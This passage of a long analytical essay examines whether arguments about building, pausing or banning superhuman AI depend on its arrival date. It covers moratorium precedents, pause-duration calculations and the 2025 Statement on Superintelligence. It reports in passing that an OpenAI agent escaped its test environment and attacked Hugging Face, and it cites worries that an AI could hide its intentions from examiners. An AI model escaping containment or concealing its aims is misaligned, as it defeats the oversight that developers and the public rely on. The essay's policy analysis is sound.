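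The 20% and the 50% are also hard to compare because the first is the chance that AI kills everyone, while the second includes other kinds of ruin. In 2026 Alexander added that if AI spares the human population, there is still a 30% chance that it permanently limits what humanity can become, or that something goes badly wrong on the way to superintelligence. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is another 24 points, so the total chance of an existential catastrophe on the path to superhuman AI is 44%. This is much closer to the 50% chance of death or ruin without AI than the original passage suggested. It also makes a pause easier to justify, because a good outcome is less likely and so waiting puts less at risk. If a ten-year pause carries a 6.7% risk, it would have to bring the 44% down to 40% to break even.

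### How a date gets into an argument

A writer can state the date openly, as wolajacy does. A stated date is easy to test, because anyone who shows that a later chance to build superintelligence will be just as good has refuted that argument for going ahead.

Rates are less obvious, because a claim about the distant future can depend on one without containing a number. In his discussion of a total stop, Alexander wrote that technology will eventually let people train an AI on any computer, so governments would have to restrict weaker and weaker machines. A commenter replied that this might be true if "eventually" meant within 100 billion years, but that it wasn't obvious over the next 10 to 300 years. The reply is fair, because "eventually" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, and a government trying to work out whether it could enforce a ban until 2100 needs to know how fast chips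 and training methods will improve.

An argument can also depend on a date because of who is meant to benefit. Another commenter on Alexander's summary listed technologies that hadn't arrived, among them a Moon base, controlled fusion and cures for cancer and ageing. AGI was about the only big advance that seemed likely to come before the commenter died. "I would like to _see_ that, at least," the commenter wrote, and so voted against a pause. For this argument to work, AGI only has to arrive within the commenter's lifetime, so a 20-year-old could make the same argument with a date too late for an 80-year-old. Bostrom considers everyone now alive instead of one person and uses death rates in his calculation, but his argument also depends on AI arriving while the people it would benefit are still alive.

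Decisions about what to do this year also depend on when superhuman AI arrives, even though the claim that it could solve climate change mentions no date. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can spend a sum of money either on clean energy, which would prevent a fifth of the damage from climate change, or on AI, which would prevent all of it if it arrived within 15 years and then worked. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 50% chance of then working, it prevents a quarter of the damage on average and is slightly the better choice. If the chance of its arriving in time is only 20%, it prevents a tenth of the damage on average, and clean energy is twice as good.

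Finally, a reader may supply a date that the writer never intended. Alexander says he wrote down his opinions in 2026 after a small quarrel with someone who had misinterpreted them. He put his forecasts, including even odds of AGI by 2034, in one section and his estimates of the danger in another. This makes the two harder to confuse, and a reader can reject the 2034 forecast without changing the 20% estimate of the danger.

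### Spending on a promised schedule

Critics of the AI industry have good reason to distrust undated promises, because people are already spending money on them. The science journalist Adam Becker wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) about technology billionaires' visions of the future. In a conversation with Justin Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he described a widespread faith that AI will "soon" lead to AGI and then to superintelligence, which will quickly solve climate change. He cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would fix the climate. He also cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who, according to Becker, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, so it should use even more energy to reach AGI as quickly as possible.

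Schmidt's argument, as Becker reports it, depends on AGI arriving soon. Burning more coal to build AGI might conceivably make sense if it arrives in 5 years and can repair the damage, but if it takes 50 years, the world will first go through half a century of extra warming. An advocate therefore can't justify a power station built this year just by saying that superhuman AI will eventually bring great benefits.

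Becker also argues that the date doesn't matter. His book concludes that "Nothing is coming to save us," as quoted in Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. He thinks Altman is wrong to expect AGI within four years, but he also argues that AGI wouldn't solve climate change even if it arrived by then. He says most of the necessary technology already exists, and the hard part is persuading people and governments to use it. In his view, a superintelligence could make that happen only by taking over the world, which nobody should want.

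This objection is equally strong whether superhuman AI is five years away or 500, so an advocate can't answer it by dropping the forecast. But it applies mainly to political problems. Ageing and cancer continue because nobody knows how to stop them, and persuasion wouldn't help. Becker's argument therefore rules out some of the benefits people expect from superhuman AI, but not the medical ones, on which Bostrom's case depends.

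Becker also points out that growth at a fixed percentage has to end, whatever AI can do. If energy use grows by 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. Becker calculates that people would then be using all the energy on Earth within a couple of centuries, all the Sun's output about 1,000 years later, and that of the whole observable universe within a few thousand more. But the long-run case for superhuman AI doesn't need growth to go on for ever. A civilisation that grew for 1,000 years and then stayed the same size for a billion would still contain an enormous number of lives.

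*What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) warns about what will be left if superintelligence doesn't arrive by the promised date. Cole Donovan worked on science policy at the White House and has long supported fusion energy research, so he is used to hearing that a revolution is one round of investment away. If fusion is late, people can keep working on other sources of energy. But advocates of superintelligence, he says, argue that society isn't organised well enough to solve its other problems and should bet on AI to solve them instead. If that bet fails, he says, governments will already have neglected clean energy and education, dismantled climate monitoring systems and weakened social safety nets, and wealth will have become more concentrated.

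Donovan doesn't show how much of this is due to hopes for superintelligence, and governments cut education and welfare for many other reasons. But his main point is hard to answer. A wrong forecast embarrasses the forecaster, but it can seriously harm everyone else if they have rebuilt their power grid around it, because revising the date won't recover the years they lost.

The political scientist Henry Farrell gives what may be the clearest example of a government acting on a forecast. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of Becker's book, he writes that the Biden administration bet America's security on AGI being close. He concluded from private conversations that prominent officials expected something like a self-improving AI soon, and that this was the main reason they stopped China from buying the most advanced chips. They thought that if the United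 States could stay ahead for a couple of years, its AI would begin to improve rapidly and give it a lasting advantage.

A two-year lead is worth a lot if the race ends in three years, but much less if it lasts 50, because China would have time to make its own chips, and the controls may even encourage it to do so. Farrell thought the bet risky because he didn't expect the current approach to produce self-improving AGI soon, and because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could do well with fewer chips. Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues have since moved toward earlier dates, so the officials' timing may turn out better than he expected. Readers can't check his private conversations, and officials may have had other reasons for the controls. But if his account is right, US policy was shaped by a date that few voters had discussed.

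A harsher version of this criticism is that the eventual claim can't fail when a deadline passes, because it doesn't depend on a date. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2030, its supporters can ask for more money in 2031 and give the same reasons. A company that wants public funds, cheap power or relief from regulation has a strong incentive to talk about the far future, because nobody can show that it has broken a promise. Hendrix summarised Becker's book as saying that whoever sets the terms of conversations about the future has power in the present, and a timeless argument might be very useful for gaining that power.

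This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the premise that humanity should build superhuman AI eventually doesn't establish how much anyone should spend on it this year. To decide that, we need to know what the money will achieve and when. A company that asks for the money should have to provide that information.

### When critics supply the date

The futurist David Wood agrees with much of Becker's portrait of the industry. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), he gives "three cheers" to Becker's warning about powerful people who overestimate their own abilities. But he objects that Becker concludes from billionaires' bad forecasts that superintelligence is imaginary.

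Becker shows at length that exponential trends slow down or stop, as Moore's law has begun to do. Wood replies that progress toward superhuman AI doesn't require a smooth trend. For him, the important question is whether AI can improve beyond its present level, and he thinks it clearly can, because engineers can still invent better chips, find new kinds of training data and design new architectures. If that progress ever enables AI to improve the design of further AI, the shape of the curve before then won't matter. Slower progress would delay that point, but wouldn't show that AI will never reach it.

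Wood also accuses Becker of treating uncertainty as a reason to be unconcerned when safety researchers decline to put an exact probability on catastrophe. Wood compares this to arguing that there is plenty of time because estimates of global warming vary, an argument Becker himself would never accept.

Wood calls the mistake of being too sure when AI will transform the world "singularity timescale determinism". Enthusiasts make this mistake, and critics who notice it then assume that everyone who discusses the subject makes it too. This seems a good description of what goes wrong when somebody cites a failed prediction to refute the claim that AI will eventually transform the world. Wood shows that the danger from superintelligence doesn't depend on a forecast, but that doesn't answer Becker's objections to spending that depends on a date.

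The computer scientist Cal Newport wants a date before he will discuss what superintelligence would do. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* responds to an interview in which Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would kill everyone but not how anybody would build it. Newport compares this to a bioethics conference talk about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker was so sure that cloned dinosaurs were coming. In Newport's account, people who worried about AI used to ask what would happen *if* superintelligence appeared, and after the release of ChatGPT they began to ask what would happen *when* it did.

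A safety researcher named Steven replied in the comments. He agreed with Newport that large language models wouldn't lead to superintelligence and that it wouldn't arrive in the next five years, but he didn't see either point as a reason to stop talking about it. He asked Newport to choose one of three positions. If Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, he should explain why a machine couldn't run whatever algorithms the brain runs, only faster and on a larger scale. If he thinks it is certainly more than 20 years away, he should defend that much confidence, given how far AI has come since 2005. And if he thinks it might arrive within 20 years, people should plan for it, as they do for retirement or for the climate in 2100.

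The researcher then made the dinosaur example more like AI. He imagined tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus. Optimists expected one in 5 years and sceptics in 15, and some founders of the field thought it might wipe out humanity. In that case, he said, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He added that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about intelligent machines in the early decades of computing, were right to worry about superintelligence even if they didn't expect it in their lifetimes.

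His argument seems stronger than Newport's. Newport is right that "when" needs more evidence than "if", and someone who says "when" should provide it. But asking what would happen if somebody built superintelligence requires only that it might be possible. The dinosaur talk sounds silly because almost nobody is trying to clone a dinosaur, but people are trying to build superintelligence.

Another commenter applied Newport's doubt more aptly, to a ban on improving today's language models. Such a ban would deprive people of useful things, so its supporters ought to show that those models are close to becoming dangerous. The commenter thought a ban on superintelligence was sensible because it would take away nothing that people already had. This distinction fits the rest of the debate, in which the timing of the danger matters less when people have to give up less to guard against it.

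A commenter on Alexander's summary thought that very few people would worry about AGI if it were several centuries away. That is probably true, and at 500 years it might even be sensible, because preparing would do little good even though the danger would be just as real. People in 1526 could have agreed that a weapon able to destroy a city would be terrible, but it is hard to think of anything they could have done about it.

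A year later, Newport took a firmer position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence, that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that many technical innovations would have to come first. A commenter answered that leading models had gone from about 2% on a difficult reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 to solving it completely by September. Newport also dismisses the idea that AI will help build its own successors, calling it an old trope. That dismissal was easier to accept before Lifland and colleagues found that AI was already speeding up AI progress.

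Newport's warning about the pursuit of superintelligence doesn't depend on any of this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames OpenAI's hurry to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. People who believe they are in a race for the fate of humanity, he argues, care less about the damage they do. The belief that superintelligence is close can cause that kind of harm whether it arrives next year, in 50 years or never.

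Only an argument that superhuman AI is impossible would defeat the eventual claim at every date. One of Newport's readers offered such an argument, based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. The reader concluded that no machine can be free of mistakes and better than humans at every problem, since it would sometimes need human help. But superintelligence doesn't have to be infallible, since the best humans make mistakes. The reader also accepted that machines might outperform people at most economically valuable work.

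### The arguments at three dates

The table applies the change-the-date test to the arguments so far. An argument that "stands" at a given date may still be bad for other reasons.

| Argument | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Where a date enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wonderful future needs more and better thinking, so humanity should build superintelligence eventually (Soares) | stands | stands | stands | nowhere |
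| Without superhuman AI, some other catastrophe will probably cut short a vast future | stands | stands | stands, if anyone is left | the rate of other dangers |
| Safety matters far more than speed (*Astronomical Waste*) | stands | stands | stands | nowhere, unless later welfare counts for less |
| Faster progress is a loss if it also brings the end forward (Ord) | stands | stands | stands | whether the end of history has a fixed date |
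| A long human future without AI would be good enough (H.F.) | stands | stands | stands | the rate of other dangers |
| AIs that replaced us might do just as well | stands | stands | stands | nowhere |
| People now alive could live far longer (Bostrom) | strong | weaker | almost no force | who benefits |
| A world without AI will probably end in death or decline within a century (Alexander, 2023) | stands | stands | stands, but the century he forecast is over | the timetable of other dangers |
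| A ten-year pause is worth its cost | if AI becomes safe enough | harder, if other dangers have grown | harder still, if they keep growing | the timetable of other dangers, and then the date of AI |
| A pause now would throw away the best chance (wolajacy) | may stand | fails | fails | a stated premise about investment today |
| AI will fix the climate, so use more energy to build it | only if AI can fix it | fails | fails | the decision to spend now |
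| Keep advanced chips from China to win the race to AGI | may stand | weak | fails | the decision to act now |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | stands | stands | stands | how soon to pass the law |
| Discuss the dangers even if the date is unknown (the reply to Newport) | stands | stands | weak | how early preparation can help |

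## Would a temporary halt become permanent?

Alexander assumes that the pause ends after ten years, but a real one might not. If governments that stop AI development tend never to restart it, anyone who wants superhuman AI to be built someday has a reason to oppose even a pause meant to be temporary. That reason doesn't depend on a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive, because on the long-run view, losing it for good is about as bad whether it would have arrived in 5 years or in 500.

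How much this worry matters depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a pause would cut this to 10%, but there is a chance *q* that nobody ever lifts the pause. If a good outcome is worth 1, and catastrophe and never launching are both worth 0, then launching now is worth 0.8 and pausing is worth 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Pausing is better if *q* is below about 11%. Someone who thinks a world without superhuman AI would be half as good as a successful launch could accept a *q* of up to 25%. H.F. would be content with such a world, and so needn't worry about *q* at all.

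### How a pause could harden

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett sorts past moratoria into two groups. Some ended quickly, such as the 2014 halt on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Others became open-ended bans. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958 and wrote the halt into a treaty in 1963. Many countries have also banned human cloning and the editing of embryos' genes, and show no sign of lifting the bans.

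Barnett describes three ways for AI to end up in the second group. Governments might ban it outright. They might extend a pause they meant to be short, as Germany did in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody builds it, which is roughly his explanation for why American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

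Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because somebody would have to show that ending it was safe. The main fear is that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof that a system had no hidden intentions, Barnett doubts that developers could supply it in decades, "or perhaps even centuries". Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI might leap ahead almost overnight. A longer pause would allow a bigger leap, which would make ending the pause more frightening. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend the pause once it existed.

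But better chips make a pause harder to enforce as well as harder to lift. Barnett estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. He concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a world government with the powers of a police state. Governments can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke the ban could become immensely rich.

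If that is right, a permanent pause is unlikely for the same reason it would be terrible. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% covers any long open-ended pause, so it can't be used as *q* in the calculation above. One commenter thought the police state was unlikely too, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first.

### Three ways to stop

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In the last, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or officials keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He gives no probability, but he compares how likely this is in three cases.

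In the first, the leading developer reaches AGI before its competitors and uses the time until they catch up to take extra precautions. This pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, unless that competitor also agrees to stop. It is unlikely to become permanent. The greater risk is that it will be too short to help, since Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months.

A moratorium by one government can last longer, and so can last too long. Bostrom thinks the risk depends on how the moratorium comes about. Officials who impose a halt for technical reasons may lift it when those reasons no longer apply, but a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful would leave politicians with little to gain by lifting it. Such a movement would include people with different aims. A contribution to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* points out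 that some supporters want a permanent ban, and that people who think a permanent ban is impossible would have to work alongside them.

The third case is a worldwide prohibition. Bostrom considers it the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for AI development to continue. With looser enforcement, work would go on in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He suggests a more limited alternative. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

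A pause by the leader is the least likely to become permanent, because competition would end it within months. A global prohibition would remove that competition and give researchers decades, but no rival would then force governments to reconsider it. Someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years would therefore need the prohibition, and would have to hope that governments eventually decide to lift it.

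### Who would end it, and how?

A commenter who supports a pause told Bostrom that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length. It would end when the world agreed to end it, either because people believed AI was safe or because they had decided to take the risk. A pause could end this way, but the commenter's argument doesn't establish how likely that is. If ending it requires worldwide agreement, any powerful country that prefers the status quo can block it. The commenter also said that a successful pause would make further progress in chips and algorithms taboo. That would prevent the sudden leap that worries Barnett, but there would be no set way to lift the taboo.

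Other supporters would rather postpone the question. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a house fire, where people put out the flames before deciding whether to use the stove again. The essay argues that the public should have a say in that decision, and that it will probably take a while for enough people to understand AI. A reader objected that stopping without a plan would be bad policy when companies have already invested so much. The comparison works if the danger from AI is real and close. But householders can tell when a fire is out and want to use their kitchen again, whereas a population that had lived without superhuman AI for thirty years might not know when the danger had passed, or want to build it.

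Yudkowsky and Soares have a plan for what comes after a halt. They think that holding humanity at its present level forever would take draconian control over what people think and do. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, their preferred "off-ramp" is biologically enhanced researchers, and they want a ban to buy time for them. In their view, today's scientists rely too heavily on trial and error for a problem that they must solve on the first attempt. They want researchers clever enough never to predict that an engineering project will finish on time and within budget unless it will.

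A public cautious enough to stop AI for decades might well stop genetic enhancement too. Barnett gives embryo gene editing as an example of a technology under a ban that may never end, and Alexander called genetic enhancement "even more bannable" than AI. Enhanced children would also need twenty years or more to become researchers, so the AI ban would have to last at least that long even if the biology worked immediately. Other methods might enhance adults, but they haven't been invented yet.

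Yudkowsky and Soares also foresee a ban ending in worse ways, through cheaper methods or a rogue group. They expect people who study existing language models to learn enough to make AI more efficient long before they learn enough to make it safe. Their claim that a ban can't last forever is therefore little comfort to someone who worries about *q*, because they think the AI that follows a ban's collapse will probably kill everyone.

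### Could anyone meet the Statement's conditions?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, would keep its prohibition in place at least until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But another, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that many had demanded in 2023.

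They also seem to disagree about whether anyone could ever meet the first condition. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke of advancing safely toward superintelligence once researchers know how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". That is a very high standard, but he presents it as a research goal. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never be met, and the ban he signed is in effect permanent.

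The second condition looks easier to meet. In a poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Many of the 64% might accept superintelligence if scientists did agree, although they could still find new reasons to refuse.

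Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the Statement's phrase "until proven safe", which was supposed to reassure people like him, because he couldn't see how safety research would continue under such a rule. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed the conditions were a compromise.

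Ball gave his reasons in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted between Ball and Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute. Ball argued that to find out whether a superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them under tight restrictions. A ban would forbid this. If governments exempted one approved group, it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball considers that dangerous too.

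Tegmark replied that other industries already follow such rules. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, and a drug company must satisfy independent experts before it can sell a medicine. He said he would be just as concerned if superintelligence were ten years away as if it were three, and that he would happily wait 20 years for a safe one.

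The reactor comparison fits Tegmark's argument better, because engineers understand reactors well enough to calculate the risk before they build one. Drugs fit Ball's argument better, because regulators let companies make a drug and test it on volunteers before deciding whether it is safe. But nobody could limit the effects of an escaped superintelligence to volunteers. So whether the prohibition could ever end seems to depend on whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems, or from theory, to judge a superintelligence they haven't built. If they can't, Ball is right that the ban would prevent anyone from meeting the condition for lifting it, but without a ban, developers would have to launch a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe.

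The Statement, however, asks only for consensus, and "proven safe" is Ball's phrase. Mowshowitz doesn't think anybody could ever prove that a superintelligence was safe. He would accept a low enough risk, as people do with most things, because never building it would also mean a large loss. Scientists who shared his view could agree to lift the prohibition at a risk of, say, one in a thousand, while scientists who demanded proof might never agree to lift it.

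### How long would a halt last?

Suppose governments have the same chance *u* of deliberately lifting a halt in each year it lasts. The halt then lasts 1/*u* years on average, and the chance that it lasts more than *n* years is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. If a catastrophe unrelated to AI comes first, nobody will ever lift the halt. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is *h*, the chance that it comes before governments lift the halt is roughly *h*/(*h* + *u*). The last column of the table uses the higher baseline risk from earlier, *h* = 0.1% a year.

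| Yearly chance of lifting | Average length | Lasts beyond 40 years | Lasts beyond 100 years | Catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.5% | 0.003% | 1% |
| 5% | 20 years | 13% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 67% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 96% | 90% | 50% |

The difference between a 5% and a 1% yearly chance of a halt being lifted is enormous for someone who wants superhuman AI to save people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. It matters much less to someone who cares about the next billion years, because most halts end safely at either rate. If launching now carries a 20% risk, a halt with a 5% lifting rate has to bring the risk from AI below 18.4% to be worthwhile on the long-run view. At a 1% rate, it has to bring the risk below 12%. At 0.1%, where a halt lasts 1,000 years on average, no improvement in safety would be enough, but the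 halt could easily be worthwhile if the baseline risk were only 0.003% a year.

If a halt has the same chance of ending every year, it will eventually end unless a catastrophe comes first. In effect, Barnett worries that this chance will fall as people get used to the halt. Suppose it starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The halt then has about a 60% chance of never ending, even if no catastrophe happens. In its first year, it would look the same as the halt in the table that lasts 20 years on average. The yearly chance could also rise, perhaps because people saw more clearly what they were missing. If it started at 1% and grew by a tenth each year, the halt would have an even chance of ending within about 22 years.

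The most useful evidence would show whether the rate rises or falls. We could look at whether similar halts become more or less popular as they age, and whether officials who promised to review them did so. For AI, it would also help to know whether safety researchers were getting closer to a test that most of them would accept. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds the next generation's views, arguing that an institution can last for 1,000 years only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and that a police state that fails to do this won't survive any better than ordinary regulation.

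### Three moratoria

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 started a voluntary moratorium that scientists everywhere observed, although many had protested. In February 1975, after a seven-month halt, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) conclude in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the early fears were greatly overstated.

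This is the most encouraging precedent, but several things made it easy to resume. The scientists who stopped also decided when to start again, and they wanted to. They had suspended only certain classes of experiments. There was also money to be made. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The closest equivalent for AI would be a leading company using up its lead on a pause. A worldwide ban would leave the decision to governments, which might be less eager to resume.

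The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops and foods in 1998 without passing a law to do so. In 1999, several governments said they would block approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing, a condition that politicians could meet by legislating. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reported that the halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn. But the approval covered only imports for food, and BioCentury's *EU gags on patents, goes for the corn* (2004) noted that permission to grow the corn was still pending. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, countries that had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization complained that so few approvals had followed that it hadn't really ended, which the Commission called "self-evidently untrue". An AI pause might likewise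 be formally lifted while regulators grant very few licences.

Whaling is the strongest example in Barnett's favor. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the commission promised to assess the effects "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits. Its account of the decision, *The 'moratorium'*, calls it a "pause" and explains that better science might have allowed some whaling to resume. The moratorium turned 40 in January 2026. Most countries that hunted whales have stopped, though a few continue through legal loopholes. A campaigner told Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) that the ban had "literally saved the great whales from extinction".

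The promise of a review didn't make the pause on whaling temporary, but the delegates weren't necessarily trapped by their own decision. Members had disagreed from the start about how many whales were left and whether whaling was acceptable at all, and science could settle only the first question. A pause on AI could likewise continue if researchers solved alignment but the public still didn't want to share the world with something smarter than themselves.

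The three moratoria lasted about 47 years in total and ended twice, which suggests that about 4% are lifted each year. If we add the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground, which is still in force, the rate falls below 2%. We can't tell from four hand-picked cases which figure is closer. The cases also can't all share a single rate, since one ended within months and two have lasted for decades. Suppose that half of all halts have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance. A new halt would then have about a 26% chance of ending in its first year, but one that had already lasted ten years would have about a 1% chance of ending in the next. An AI pause that continued past its first few opportunities to end would therefore be much more worrying than one that had just begun.

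An AI halt might end sooner than the ban on whaling. Few people miss whale meat, but superhuman AI could be worth more than any product in history, and many companies already want to build it. Cheaper computing would also let more and more people break an AI ban. AI Impacts thinks these pressures are weaker than they look, because policymakers hear grand promises about many technologies and can't tell which are true, and because algorithms would improve more slowly once investors and researchers had left. It points out that no American company that started building a nuclear reactor after 1978 finished one until 2023, and that the rest of the economy kept growing without a police state.

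Most of the global halts that AI Impacts has found lasted about 50 years, and it admits that there is much less evidence about halts of 1,000 years. This history is too short to show whether a halt that lasts 50 years is likely to become permanent.

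## What does it mean to aim a policy at the short term?

Since nobody knows how a halt would turn out over centuries, it is tempting to leave the far future alone and ask what governments should do about AI now. But people who want policy to concentrate on "the short term" may have any of four things in mind:

- *A short life*: the policy lasts for a few months or years.
- *Early benefits*: people gain from it soon.
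- *A short timeline*: it is a good idea only if very capable AI arrives soon.
- *Present evidence*: it responds to something that has already happened.

### Four policies

The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, contains a short-lived policy. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Workers and local officials could use that information within months, so the rule has early benefits, but it might be just as useful in 2060.

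A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, which the AI Futures Project lists among its options for slowing AI down, is a policy that needs a short timeline. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted, so a pause could last about that long. The Project expects the most dangerous stage of development to take only eighteen months at full speed. An extra year is a lot of time if that stage is about to begin, but pausing today's models for a year would achieve very little if it is fifty years away.

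Some policies respond to present evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agent had escaped from its test environment during an evaluation, and that the company had deliberately left some safeguards off. Two days after OpenAI took responsibility, Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

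| Policy | Short life | Early benefits | Needs a short timeline | Responds to present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override state laws for three years | yes | for developers | no | not to evidence of danger |
| Disclose layoffs related to AI | not necessarily | yes | no | if layoffs have begun |
| Pause the most advanced models for a year | yes | only if the danger is near | yes | partly |
| Power to shut down a risky model | not necessarily | in an emergency | no | yes |

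A policy with a short life can still have permanent effects. If superhuman AI is fifty years away, a three-year block on state laws deprives the states of three years of practice at regulating it. But if it arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the block could cover the whole period in which the states might have made a difference. Lawmakers can vote for the block without a forecast, but how much they give up depends on when superhuman AI arrives.

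### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some people think policy should aim at early benefits because nobody can predict later ones. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that nobody would start a disastrous war because of calculations about the next billion years. Even in housing policy, where researchers have plenty of data, experts disagree about what a rule will do over twenty or thirty years. He therefore supports speeding up AI for the effects he thinks we can foresee, chiefly better medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people now alive. He says anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future has to show that the delay would have a "permanent and predictable" effect on it.

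The usual reply is that extinction is an exception. We can't predict what people will want or how they will live in a million years, but we can predict that there will be no people then if everyone dies in 2030. We only need to forecast whether AI is likely to kill everyone in the next few years and whether a given policy would make that less likely.

Barnett has two answers to this reply. One is that AIs that replaced us might do just as well. That answer doesn't cover every kind of extinction. A commenter mentioned engineered pandemics, which could kill everyone before AI was able to run the power stations it depends on, leaving neither humans nor AIs.

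Barnett's other answer is that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it. If humans are going to lose control sooner or later, prevention gains them decades or centuries, which is very little on an astronomical scale. A commenter accepted that humans will probably lose control in the end, but said that Barnett's answer works only if this is certain. If a future under human control is much better than one under AI control, even a 1% chance that prevention lasts for a billion years is worth ten million years on average. For prevention to be worth no more than a decade, that chance would have to be no higher than one in 100 million. It is hard to see how anyone who distrusts long-range forecasts could be that confident that humans will eventually lose control.

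Another commenter objected that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms of AI and then take the benefits for granted. The commenter said new drugs need at least seven years to win approval, so even if AGI arrives in 2030, it may not much affect the drugs people take until the early 2040s. Barnett himself argues that medical progress depends on much more than discoveries. More research funding in 1925 wouldn't have given the world MRI scanners, because they needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. From this he argues that narrow medical AI isn't enough and that we need general-purpose AI workers. But those workers would also have to build factories and run clinical trials, so the benefits he calls foreseeable may be a decade or two away, where by his own account forecasts become unreliable.

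The arrival of superhuman AI would make this worse. A third commenter suggested that how far ahead we can predict depends on how much the world changes rather than on how many years pass. If the economy grew ten times as fast, we might predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. Someone who counts only predictable effects could then say very little, good or bad, about life after superhuman AI, even if it arrived next year.

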